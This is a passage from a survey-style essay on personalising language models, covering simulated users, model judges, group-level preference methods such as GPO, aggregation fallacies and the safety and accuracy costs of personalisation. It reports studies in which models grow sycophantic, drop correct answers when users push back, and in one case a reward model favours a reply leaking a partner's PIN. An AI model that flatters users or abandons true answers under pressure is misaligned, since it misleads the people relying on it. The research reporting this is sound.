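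Simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as remote work or universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict or events after GPT-4o was trained. Giving the simulator the participant's real opening prompt left its accuracy about the same, so topic choice alone does not explain the poor predictions. Simulated users were also much more alike than real ones, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

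Simulated users' messages also sounded less natural, with an automatic score of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 7.3 for real users' messages. Simulated users were more sycophantic (3.4 against 1.2) and more likely to repeat details from their profiles word for word. As a result, the models under test were more sycophantic and much more opinionated than they were with people.

These differences changed how conversations developed. With real people, each extra point of sycophancy from the user predicted 0.15 points more from the model in its next turn, and sycophancy from the model predicted more from the user. With simulated users, each extra point from the user predicted 0.08 points less from the model. A developer relying on simulation could therefore miss a cycle of mutual sycophancy that occurs with real users.

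GPT-4o with a written profile is a common but basic simulator, and Kirk and colleagues do not treat its performance as the best that simulation can achieve. They recommend shuffling the order of models, starting conversations from current news and matching how real people write.

Examples of a person's past judgements can also help a model predict new ones. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 judgements from each of 21 trained annotators on each of two tasks. It then gave language models up to eight of an annotator's judgements, sometimes with the annotator's explanations, and asked them to predict others. Accuracy improved by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge with no information about the annotator, and explanations helped most. However, annotators whose views differed from the consensus were harder to simulate. These people have the most to gain from personalisation,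 so a simulator's average accuracy may overstate how well it works for them.

### Judges who are not the user

Researchers often validate a model judge against people, but those people are rarely the users. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases, but the annotators were nine graduate students judging responses written for someone else's profile. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a model judge scores how faithfully a simulator imitates a user, and the researchers checked the judge against their own labels. High agreement in these tests shows that a model's judgements about a profile or conversation resemble another reader's, but not that the user would agree with them.

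In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that model judges can disagree even with these outside readers. They extracted facts about users from real chatbot conversations, and three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a set of new prompts. Five language models answered the prompts with and without the relevant facts. The annotators compared the answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised answer.

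The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. The five model judges overestimated the benefit of personalisation even on average, with mean ratings between 3.41 and 4.02, compared with the annotators' 3.18. Several judges gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the annotators showed almost no such preference.

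The judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with the average human rating. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3. The annotators did not agree closely with each other either, with a rank correlation of 0.325. If that is typical of any two annotators, a fourth annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the first three, so the best model judges ordered the answers almost as well as a fourth annotator would. A perfect predictor of what the annotators had in common would reach about 0.77, so disagreement between annotators does not fully explain the models' low correlations.

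None of these figures measures agreement with the user. Strangers saw no benefit in 54.6% of cases, but the people the answers were written for might have judged them differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the user should ideally be the judge.

Their results also show why agreement between several model judges is weak evidence. When deciding which facts were relevant, the models agreed with each other more than the annotators did. The average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 between models and 0.43 between annotators, but only 0.30 between a model and an annotator. The models marked 40 to 60% of facts as relevant, compared with about 20% for each annotator. A second model judge is likely to make the same error as the first.

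### Testing individuals and populations together

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, introduce ReliMap, a framework that tests a simulator at both levels. Individual reliability is the share of people whose answers the simulator predicts correctly. Population error is the total variation distance between the predicted distribution of answers $p$ and the true one $q$:

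$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$$

This is the share of predicted answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

The researchers tested language models on questions about political parties, immigration and religion, and on public reactions to a company's stock collapse. As the models received more information about each person, both measures generally improved, but not always together. In one case, a large Qwen model received 12.5% and then 25% of the available facts about each person before predicting their attitude to immigration.

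| Answer | True share | Predicted with 12.5% of the facts | Predicted with 25% of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

The extra information raised individual accuracy by a relative 9% or so, but population error also rose, from 0.197 to 0.218, and the model predicted "quite good" far too often. Across three models, accuracy and population fit moved in opposite directions in 26% of the steps where the researchers added information. Some of these cases may be noise, because many of the changes were small.

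Population error stopped falling after about 50 to 100 simulated people, because the remaining error came from systematic bias rather than a small sample. These tests used fixed answer categories, so the figures may not carry over to judgements of chatbot conversations. Still, a researcher who makes claims about both levels has to validate the simulator at both.

### Which claims can simulation support?

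The case for simulation is strongest when a developer needs to compare many models cheaply. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine language models for maths tutoring or writing documents. They had GPT-4o imitate those people, using detailed profiles of their knowledge, preferences and style. The resulting scores had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without the detailed profiles. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, and a human one $5.33 or $6.50.

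These correlations support conclusions about averages. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups of conversations, defined by model and by difficulty or document type, to reduce the noise in single ratings. But when two people wrote about the same topic with the same model, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases. The researchers also built each profile from the conversation they wanted to simulate, which gave the simulator information it would not have about a new user.

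Simulation is less reliable for estimating how well a model will perform with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users were too cooperative, which inflated the success rates of AI agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so researchers cannot correct the error by subtracting a constant.

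| Claim | What simulation can contribute |
|---|---|
| A method can learn preferences of a specified kind | A direct test, because the researchers know the simulated users' preferences |
| One model is much better than another on average | Useful evidence, if the simulator has matched people on similar models and tasks |
| A response contains irrelevant personal details | Useful evidence from a model judge, if human annotators confirm its judgements |
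| Personal tuning is slightly better than pooled tuning | Weak evidence, because simulator bias can exceed the difference |
| This user prefers the personalised model | A prediction to check with the user |

The third claim concerns irrelevant personalisation, a fault that an outsider can see. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge agreed with six annotators about this fault 82 to 97% of the time. Outsiders are much less able to tell whether a user would enjoy a response or find it intrusive.

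Running 500 simulated conversations for each of 20 candidate methods would cost a developer about $1,000 in total at the prices in SimulatorArena, compared with around $60,000 for human conversations. The developer could use simulation to discard the clearly weak methods, then spend about $9,000 testing the best three with people. This works only if the simulator can identify weak methods, so the developer should first check its results against human judgements of a few of the methods. A small difference in simulation is not a good reason to discard a method. The final test of a personalised model needs the users whose preferences it learned.

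## Does matching a group mean matching its members?

A model may match a population but misrepresent the groups within it, or match a group but misrepresent its members, so an evaluator can go wrong at either level.

### Errors that cancel

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose an answer, and a model swaps the two shares. The total variation distance between the model's answers and people's answers is 0.6 for each group but zero for the population.

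The same measure applies to individuals if we assume that each person always gives the same answer. Someone who always picks A is then at a distance of 0.2 from a model that picks A for them 80% of the time. The table compares several models this way.

| How the model answers | Distance for the population | Distance for each group | Average distance for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the groups' shares | 0 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
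| Picks A half the time for everyone | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Follows each group's true shares | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Always gives the group's majority answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Gives each person's own answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five models match the population perfectly. The model that follows each group's true shares of answers also matches both groups, but it is further from the average member than the model that always gives the majority answer. The majority model, however, is wrong every time for the same fifth of each group.

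If each member instead chose their group's more popular answer 80% of the time, matching the group's shares would also match every member exactly. As with anonymous votes, the shares alone cannot show which case applies.

In general, the population's distance is at most the weighted average of the groups' distances:

$$\mathrm{TVD}_{\text{population}} \le \sum_g w_g\, \mathrm{TVD}_g$$

If the error for the population is large, the error for at least one group must therefore be large too, but groups can have large errors even when the population error is small. The same inequality holds between a group and its members.

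### The ecological fallacy

A correlation across groups can differ from the correlation among individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed this in 1950 with US census data. Among individuals, being born abroad had a weak positive correlation with being illiterate (0.118). Across states, the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate had a negative correlation (−0.526). Immigrants tended to live in states with high literacy, so the state figures gave the wrong sign for individuals. Inferring facts about individuals from data about groups became known as the ecological fallacy, a term that *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* dates to 1958.

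Researchers can also make the error in the other direction, from members to groups. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls it the atomistic fallacy when a researcher finds a relationship among individuals and assumes that it holds among groups or organisations.

*Mind the level*, a critique of two psychological studies that relied on national data, gives an example of both errors. Religiosity and life satisfaction correlated at −0.50 across nations, but meta-analyses of individuals find that more religious people tend to be more satisfied. Someone with only the national data would wrongly expect religious people to be less satisfied than others, and someone with only the individual data would wrongly expect religious countries to be more satisfied than others.

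A chatbot developer could make the same mistakes. If countries with older populations rate cautious answers higher, it does not follow that older people like caution. Conversely, even if people who enjoy humour rate a model higher than others in their country do, the countries with the most such people may still rate it poorly, perhaps because it writes badly in their languages.

### What Group Preference Optimization matches

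*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) targets preferences at the group level. Its method, GPO, adds a small separate model that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples. The language model stays unchanged and only converts each survey question and answer option into a list of numbers, $x_i$. The added model learns to predict $y_i^g$, the share of group $g$ that chose that option.

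In each training step, the software picks a group at random and splits its survey questions in two. The module sees the group's answers to the first part and has to predict its answers to the rest. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}^g\big)\right]$$

where $m$ is the number of examples with visible answers, $n$ is the total and $\theta$ stands for the module's parameters. After practising on many groups, the module can make predictions for a new one from 15 or 20 examples, without further training.

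Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, using multiple-choice surveys. For the US groups, whose answer options have a natural order, the score was

$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance that answers must move along the scale}}{N-1}$$

with $N$ options, so 1 is a perfect match. With one language model, GPO scored 0.946 on US groups it had not trained on. Across the tests, it beat the next best method by an average of 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. Adding a written description of the group to the module's input lowered the 0.946 to 0.926. Descriptions of people were also of little use in PRISM-X, where the model prompted with user information did worst.

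These results support the claim that GPO can use a few of a group's answers to predict how the group divides on other survey questions. They do not show that the group's members would like a chatbot built with GPO. The 22 groups also overlap. A conservative Black woman with a low income belongs to at least four of them, and GPO could make four different predictions about the same question without indicating which one fits her.

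Zhao and colleagues ran a separate test on individuals, with 100 people from each of 15 surveys. The module predicted 18 of each person's answers from 12 others. GPO was more accurate than the other methods, but it used each person's own answers, so the test does not show that a group's answers can be used instead.

A developer must still turn the predictions into chatbot responses. Always picking the answer with the highest predicted share would remove disagreement that the module predicted correctly. Group training may also affect safety, which the next section discusses.

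### The right average from the wrong groups

A survey experiment on affordable housing is a real example of errors cancelling out. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight language models with 843 US respondents. Each respondent rated their support for a housing project on a four-point scale, once for a site 2 miles from home and once for a site an eighth of a mile away. Each model answered the same questions in 720 sessions, playing renters, mortgage holders and outright owners who were Democrats, Republicans or Independents.

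People's support fell by 0.465 points when the project was closer, and it fell 0.285 points further among owners than among renters. Only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, reproduced this difference within the 0.20-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

| Owner–renter difference | People | Qwen 2.5 14B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 | +0.01 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 | +0.29 |
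| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 | −0.17 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 | +0.04 |

Qwen almost eliminated the difference among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents. The close match also depended on giving each party equal weight. When Cai and colleagues weighted the parties and types of owner by their shares of the human sample, the error grew from 0.04 to 0.11, although Qwen was still the closest model. The match depended on averaging over question order as well. Qwen's owner–renter difference changed by 0.367 points depending on which site came first, more than the human difference it was supposed to reproduce. People showed no detectable order effect.

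The models' answers also varied less within groups than people's did. Cai and colleagues compared the variance of human and model answers in 27 cells, each combining a party, a type of housing tenure and a question about support. In the median cell, Qwen's answers had about a tenth of the variance of people's. For three other models the median was zero, so in at least half the cells every session gave the same answer. One of these three, Phi-4, had the most accurate cell averages of all eight models, so a developer who chose a model by its group averages would have picked one that showed almost no disagreement within groups.

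The mismatch between Qwen and people is too large to be explained by small human samples. In the cells for the two sites, the total variation distance between them averaged 0.56, compared with 0.10 between two human samples of matching size. The design probably explains some of the compression. Sessions in the same cell differed only in question order and random sampling, whereas people with the same party and tenure differ in age, income and experience of housing. Richer profiles might produce more varied answers. Larger models might also do better, since those tested had at most 14 billion parameters.

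Missing answers caused a further problem. In a follow-up that varied the questions asked before the housing items, Mistral 7B gave complete answers under all four conditions in only 29 of 180 matched sets. All 29 were for Democrats, so dropping the incomplete sets would have left no other group to analyse.

### Estimating the views of more specific groups

Language models can estimate a group's average well. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), models estimated what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as averaging the judgements of three to five people.

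One member is a poor guide to a group, so even a model with a sizeable error can estimate the group's view better than a few members' judgements do. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, a single woman's yes-or-no judgement has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ as an estimate of that share. Averaging five women's judgements reduces this to 0.042. A model that is wrong by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 0.04, which is slightly lower. However, its estimate doesn't identify which women are in the 30% who disagree.

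A model can also score well by learning which comments most people find toxic, without distinguishing between groups. To test for this, Amin and colleagues calculated the difference between two groups' judgements of each comment and correlated it with the difference the model predicted. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people asked to estimate their own group's views. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human estimates but only 0.05 to 0.08 for several models.

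The researchers then used safety judgements from DICES-350 and found that error often, but not always, grows as a group becomes more specific. All 16 models made larger errors as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But when it narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those with no more than a high school education, several models' errors fell. Amin and colleagues suggest that young men may be well represented in training data.

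Some of the growth in measured error may come from the human data. If 30% of a group would call a conversation unsafe, an average from 50 raters adds about 0.004 to the model's expected squared error, and one from 10 raters adds 0.021. Measured error would therefore rise as groups shrink, even if the model's estimates stayed equally good. Because all DICES-350 raters judged the same conversations, a few unusually strict people in a small group could also shift every average in the same direction, which would look like a bias in the model. However, sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Generation Z groups also became smaller.

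### What a national average hides

Cultural alignment research often uses countries as groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm without reflecting substantial disagreement within the country.

Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in an equally large one prefer direct answers. The majorities disagree, but 96% of the total variance in preferences is within the countries rather than between them. A chatbot that gives everyone their country's majority style will satisfy 60% of users, compared with 50% for one that uses the same style everywhere. It also exaggerates the difference between the countries from 20 percentage points to 100. Wu and Bodhwani describe a metric that detects this kind of exaggeration, called caricature, and the opposite error, called flattening, in which a model makes countries too similar.

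Naming the country in a prompt may move a model in the right direction but too far. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the improvement as

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

where $D$ is a distance such as total variation, $P_H^g$ is the human distribution for group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's default and $P_{s=g}$ is its output when told to represent the group. If 60% of a country prefers direct answers, a model that moves from 50% to 90% has responded to the prompt, but $\Delta_g$ is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, so it now represents the country less well.

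A model can predict a group's answers closely overall and still miss a minority. In another of their examples, a group's answers split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten gave.

### Finer groups, smaller samples and partial pooling

Dividing a country by age, religion or region can reveal disagreement that its average hides, but each division leaves fewer people behind each estimate. Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small group's own average and using the population's average for everyone. A simple version is

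$$\hat p_g = \lambda_g\, \bar y_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\bar y, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}$$

Here $\bar y_g$ is the average among the $n_g$ people sampled from the group, $\bar y$ is the population average, $\tau^2$ is the variance of true averages between groups, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between people within a group. The weight $\lambda_g$ on the group's own data rises with its sample size.

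The table assumes that groups' true shares average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Errors are root mean squares, in percentage points. Using the population average for every group would give an error of 10.

| People sampled from the group | Weight on the group's own average | Error of the group's own average | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 22 | 9 |
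| 25 | 0.50 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

With only five people sampled from a group, a separate estimate for that group is much worse than ignoring group membership. Partial pooling does better than either approach at every sample size, but only on average over groups. If 80% of an unusual group prefers direct answers and the sample has 25 members, the pooled estimate will average 65%, so the method makes distinctive minorities look more like everyone else. Pooling towards similar groups can reduce this bias if the analyst chooses groups that really are similar. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state their pooling assumptions, report the size of each group and check the model on questions where groups agree, because any group differences in its output there are stereotypes.

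Multilevel models extend this approach by estimating variation at several levels at once, including between individuals. They can pull a person's estimate towards the group's average, just as the formula pulls a group's estimate towards the population's. The estimate for a new user who has given little feedback is then mostly the group's average.

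## What happens to shared standards when training targets individuals or groups?

A model can fit a user or a group closely and still break a standard meant for everyone. Suppose someone likes confident answers and marks down any reply that admits doubt. A model trained on that person's ratings may learn to sound certain about a drug dose it has got wrong. If the developer measures only how well the replies fit the user, the score goes up because the test doesn't check the dose. The data, training and evaluation all target the individual, so they match. But they don't support the conclusion that the model is good, which also depends on accuracy. PRISM-X reports a milder case, in which the personal model had the highest average score for sycophancy.

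### The "personalisation tax"

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, looked for losses of this kind in reward models, most of them built on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They compared eight methods on three datasets:

- **P-SOUPS:** six simulated users have opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. At least one dissents on every pair of responses.
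- **Personal-LLM:** eight existing reward models play the part of users, and at least one dissents on 87% of pairs.
- **TL;DR:** five human annotators judge summaries of Reddit posts and disagree on 49% of pairs.

The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
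| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Reward model with a learned embedding for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden summary of the user's taste | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
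| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |

Dong and colleagues report differences between methods of up to 36%. The largest is on P-SOUPS, between the model given only user IDs and the one with user embeddings, which is trained with the same kind of two-part loss as the personal model in PRISM-X. On TL;DR, the best method beat the untrained reward model by only 3 points. The P-SOUPS gap comes from simulated users who never contradict themselves and who were designed to have opposing tastes, so it is probably close to the largest gap a developer could expect.

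The averages don't show the results for one user in Personal-LLM who usually disagrees with the majority. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the embedding method 57% and the user's own model 71%. GPO reached 81% for this user but fell below 50% for two others. It did best with new users, predicting 83% of their choices from only 30 examples each.

The researchers tested for what they call a "personalization tax" by further training a reward model that was already good at general tasks, then running it on RewardBench, a public test of reward-model accuracy. The table shows the results after training on P-SOUPS.

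| | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 51% | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 70% | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Separate model for each user | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |

The separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, less than the "up to 20%" that Dong and colleagues give for both in their summary. The 20-point loss was on ordinary chat. After training on Personal-LLM, the models lost 4 points on safety and 1 on reasoning, and after training on TL;DR they lost nothing on either.

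The pooled model did worse on safety than the separate models on all three datasets. It lost 22 points on P-SOUPS and 9 on Personal-LLM, while the separate models lost 10 and 4. On TL;DR it lost 5 points, while the separate models gained 1. Personalisation therefore cannot be the whole cause. A more likely explanation is that further training on a narrow dataset makes a reward model lose some of what it learned before, and that contradictory votes make this worse. The comparison does not prove this, because each separate model also learned from only one user's share of the data. But these results give developers no reason to expect pooling the same data to be safer.

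RewardBench scores reward models, but Rezk and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the responses it helps produce. Two of the three datasets are also synthetic, and Llama 2 7B is an old model.

### Later evidence on facts and safety

Several later studies offer related evidence, though not replications, by testing the answers of personalised models, which are closer to what users receive. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) finds, across 14 models from five families, that adding a user's preferences to the prompt can make answers less factually reliable. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) also finds that personalisation can distort factual answers. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), chatbots that remembered harmless details about a user were generally easier to push into unsafe replies than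 chatbots with no memory. Safety fell more in systems that stored detailed memories than in those that stored abstract ones.

The effect of personalisation on accuracy varies with the task. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a series of personas. When the prompt also stated the style each persona wanted, accuracy fell from 48% to 33% on competition maths problems but rose from 67% to 73% on TruthfulQA.

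One remedy is to have the model answer without the persona and then restyle the answer. This brought maths accuracy back to 48%, but the share of style preferences the answers met fell from 69% to 18%. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward that includes both goals. For the answer $a_i$ to a member of group $i$, among $m$ groups that receive the same question, the reward is

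$$r_i = r_{\text{truth}}(a_i) + \lambda_{\text{pref}}\, r_{\text{pref}}(a_i) - \lambda_{\text{cons}} \left| r_{\text{truth}}(a_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{\text{truth}}(a_j) \right|$$

The first term rewards a correct answer, the second rewards the group's preferred style, and the third penalises differences in accuracy between groups. The trained model solved 47% of the maths problems and met 70% of the style preferences, so a developer does not always have to choose between accuracy and style.

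The third term also penalises a group's correct answer when the other groups' answers are wrong. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and only one of eight groups gets a correct answer, that answer earns $1 - 0.875\,\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ before style is counted. A wrong answer for that group would have earned 0, so a weight above about 1.14 would favour eight equally wrong answers. Consistency between groups is part of the standard only if the answers are also true. The result also depends on invented personas, and GPT-4o both supplied the preference labels and judged the fit.

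### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

Group training can change a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to the group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026; not the team behind GPO) measured both the intended gain and the side effects. They used three methods to adapt four small open models to each of 13 US groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status, producing 156 adapted models.

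The training data came from Pew surveys. For each question, a language model wrote replies arguing for the different answers, and the favoured reply was the one that argued for the group's most common answer. The three methods were DPO on pairs of favoured and unfavoured replies, ordinary fine-tuning on the favoured replies, and only naming the group in the prompt.

The evaluation first measured how often a model's preferred answer to a new survey question matched the group's most common answer. DPO raised the average from about 40% to 47%, but the same amount of training helped some groups more than others.

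| Group | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 13 |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 7 |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 9 |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 3 |
| Never married | 40% | 49% | 9 |
| Married or partnered | 40% | 45% | 5 |

The differences in gain within these three pairs were statistically significant, but those for education and income were not.

The second side used seven measures of sycophancy. Three used Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A model judge rated how far each reply validated the poster, accepted the poster's framing and avoided a direct verdict. The other four used factual questions where a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's. In both kinds of test, the model was told which group it had been trained to match only in the prompted condition.

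After group training, between 37 and 81% of the adapted models were less sycophantic than their starting model on the factual tests, depending on the method and measure. With DPO, the groups differed by more than chance on three of the seven measures: validation and the two measures of giving way when challenged. For example, Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 18.5% of questions after training on Democrats' opinions and on 25.3% after training on Republicans'. The other three models had a gap in the same direction, but it was only 1 to 2.4 percentage points.

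These changes often cancel in an average, as errors for different groups can. To measure the cancellation, Zhao and colleagues compared two summaries of the standardised changes $\tilde\Delta_k$ on the $K = 7$ measures:

$$D^{\text{signed}} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \tilde\Delta_k\right|, \qquad D^{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left|\tilde\Delta_k\right|$$

The second was twice as large as the first on average. Of the 52 models trained with DPO, nine had a signed average close to zero even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

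Only some of these changes breach a shared standard. Dropping a correct answer under pressure is a loss for any user. Validating the author of a Reddit post less warmly is not clearly better or worse, and Zhao and colleagues decline to count it as a loss. It may not even be a change in sycophancy, because a model that has learned one party's views about family or work may judge a family dispute differently. The researchers trained each model only once. Because they did not train models on randomly formed groups, it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the groups' opinions and how much would come from any training of this kind.

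Training on safety judgements had narrower effects in another experiment. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, then trained seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings of toxicity scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, while training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242. The researchers found no significant effect on the quality they had not trained for, such as emotional awareness after training on toxicity. This is evidence against the idea that training on one group's ratings generally worsens other qualities, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

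### When the shared score is too narrow

The opposite mismatch occurs when a developer scores a model with one general measure and treats legitimate variation as a fault. Ma and colleagues found that even the best general reward model they tested failed to predict about a quarter of individuals' choices.

Dialect is a clearer case, since an answer's quality should not depend on the variety of English it uses. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language, using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that revealed the PIN. After translation, it scored the reply with the PIN higher.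 A reward model that seems to apply one standard to everyone can therefore protect some speakers less well than others.

The evidence that reward models score the dialect itself lower is weaker. When the responses were machine-translated, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. On pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 tended, slightly or clearly, to score the African American Language text higher. Awkward translations may partly explain the first result, but the second test was also unusual because the models scored the texts without any prompt.

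Safety labels can hide variation too. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, men judged the same responses 18% less toxic than women did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites these data to argue that a single label can encode whose values define harm. Training on all the separate ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous items only. The unanimous set was much smaller, which may explain its smaller reduction. Having fewer labels is less likely to explain why majority votes did worse than separate ratings, because averaging the ratings also left one label per item and reduced toxicity by 0.229.

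*PluriHarms* (2026), which has 100 harm ratings for each prompt, reports that safety models predict a person's judgements better when they adapt to that person. This shows that people differ about harm in ways a model can learn, but not whether a chatbot should act on each person's view. For example, someone may sincerely see no harm in instructions for poisoning a neighbour, but the neighbour still has a claim to protection.

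### What to personalise and what to hold fixed

The poisoning case suggests a division. A developer can leave a matter to the user when it mainly affects the user and reasonable people want different things. A matter needs a shared standard when there is a correct answer, or when a mistake would harm someone who had no say in the choice. In symbols, the developer would look for the policy that maximises

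$$\mathbb{E}_{u,\,x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,u)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,y) \ge c$$

where $s$ is the shared score and $c$ is the minimum acceptable level. The personal reward depends on the user $u$, but $s$ and $c$ do not.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) suggests either building safety constraints into the training of personal reward models or passing their outputs through a shared safety filter. Adding a shared score to the personal reward is simpler but gives weaker protection. Suppose a user scores a flattering falsehood at 10 and the truth at 4, and the shared score is 0 for the falsehood and 1 for the truth. With a weight of 5 on the shared score, the falsehood totals 10 and the truth 9. Requiring a shared score of at least 1 would rule out the falsehood however highly the user rated it. But a filter with the faults that Mire and colleagues found would fail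 some groups more often than others.

Many matters don't fall neatly on one side:

| Matter | Plausible level | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a maths problem | Shared standard | The amount of explanation can still vary by user |
| Tone and dialect | Individual | A warm tone can shade into flattery |
| Local customs and laws | Country or community | Members disagree, and some laws are unjust |
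| Violent scenes in a video game script | The organisation using the model | Someone has to decide which organisations qualify |

*SafeWorld* (2024) treats part of safety as dependent on local customs and laws. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) argues that one fixed safety policy is too restrictive and proposes that authorised users, such as a video game company's safety experts, supply their own rules.

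### Who decides which matters are fixed?

The word "authorised" leaves open who should grant the authority. Dividing personal from shared matters raises the same problem, because someone has to judge which questions individual preferences should not settle, and people disagree about that too. Asking the public does not resolve this, because the answer depends on who is asked. In simulations with small panels of raters, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that Generation Z panels flagged a larger number of biased images than panels of Millennials or Generation X. Age made no large difference for explicit and violent images. Experts could decide instead, but in DICES-350 they often disagreed with the majority of raters.

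The objection is strongest where the standard is itself a community's opinion, as with the Reddit verdicts in the sycophancy study. It is much weaker for a maths answer or a stranger's PIN, where it is clear even without a theory of legitimate authority that the user's taste should not set the standard. Agreement between groups, as on violent images, is some evidence that a standard is widely shared, but it cannot prove that the standard is right.

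A developer who refuses to personalise still decides which standards users share. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) points out that common training methods build a centrally determined norm into one model and apply it to every user. A uniform chatbot gives everyone the same tone, dialect and degree of caution as well as the same facts, so its developer has made all of these shared standards, perhaps without meaning to.

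## How can data, training and evaluation be held to one level?

A developer has to choose a level before data, training and evaluation can all target it, and researchers disagree about which level should be the default.

### The argument for personal targets

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gârbacea argues that language models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones. The argument has six premises:

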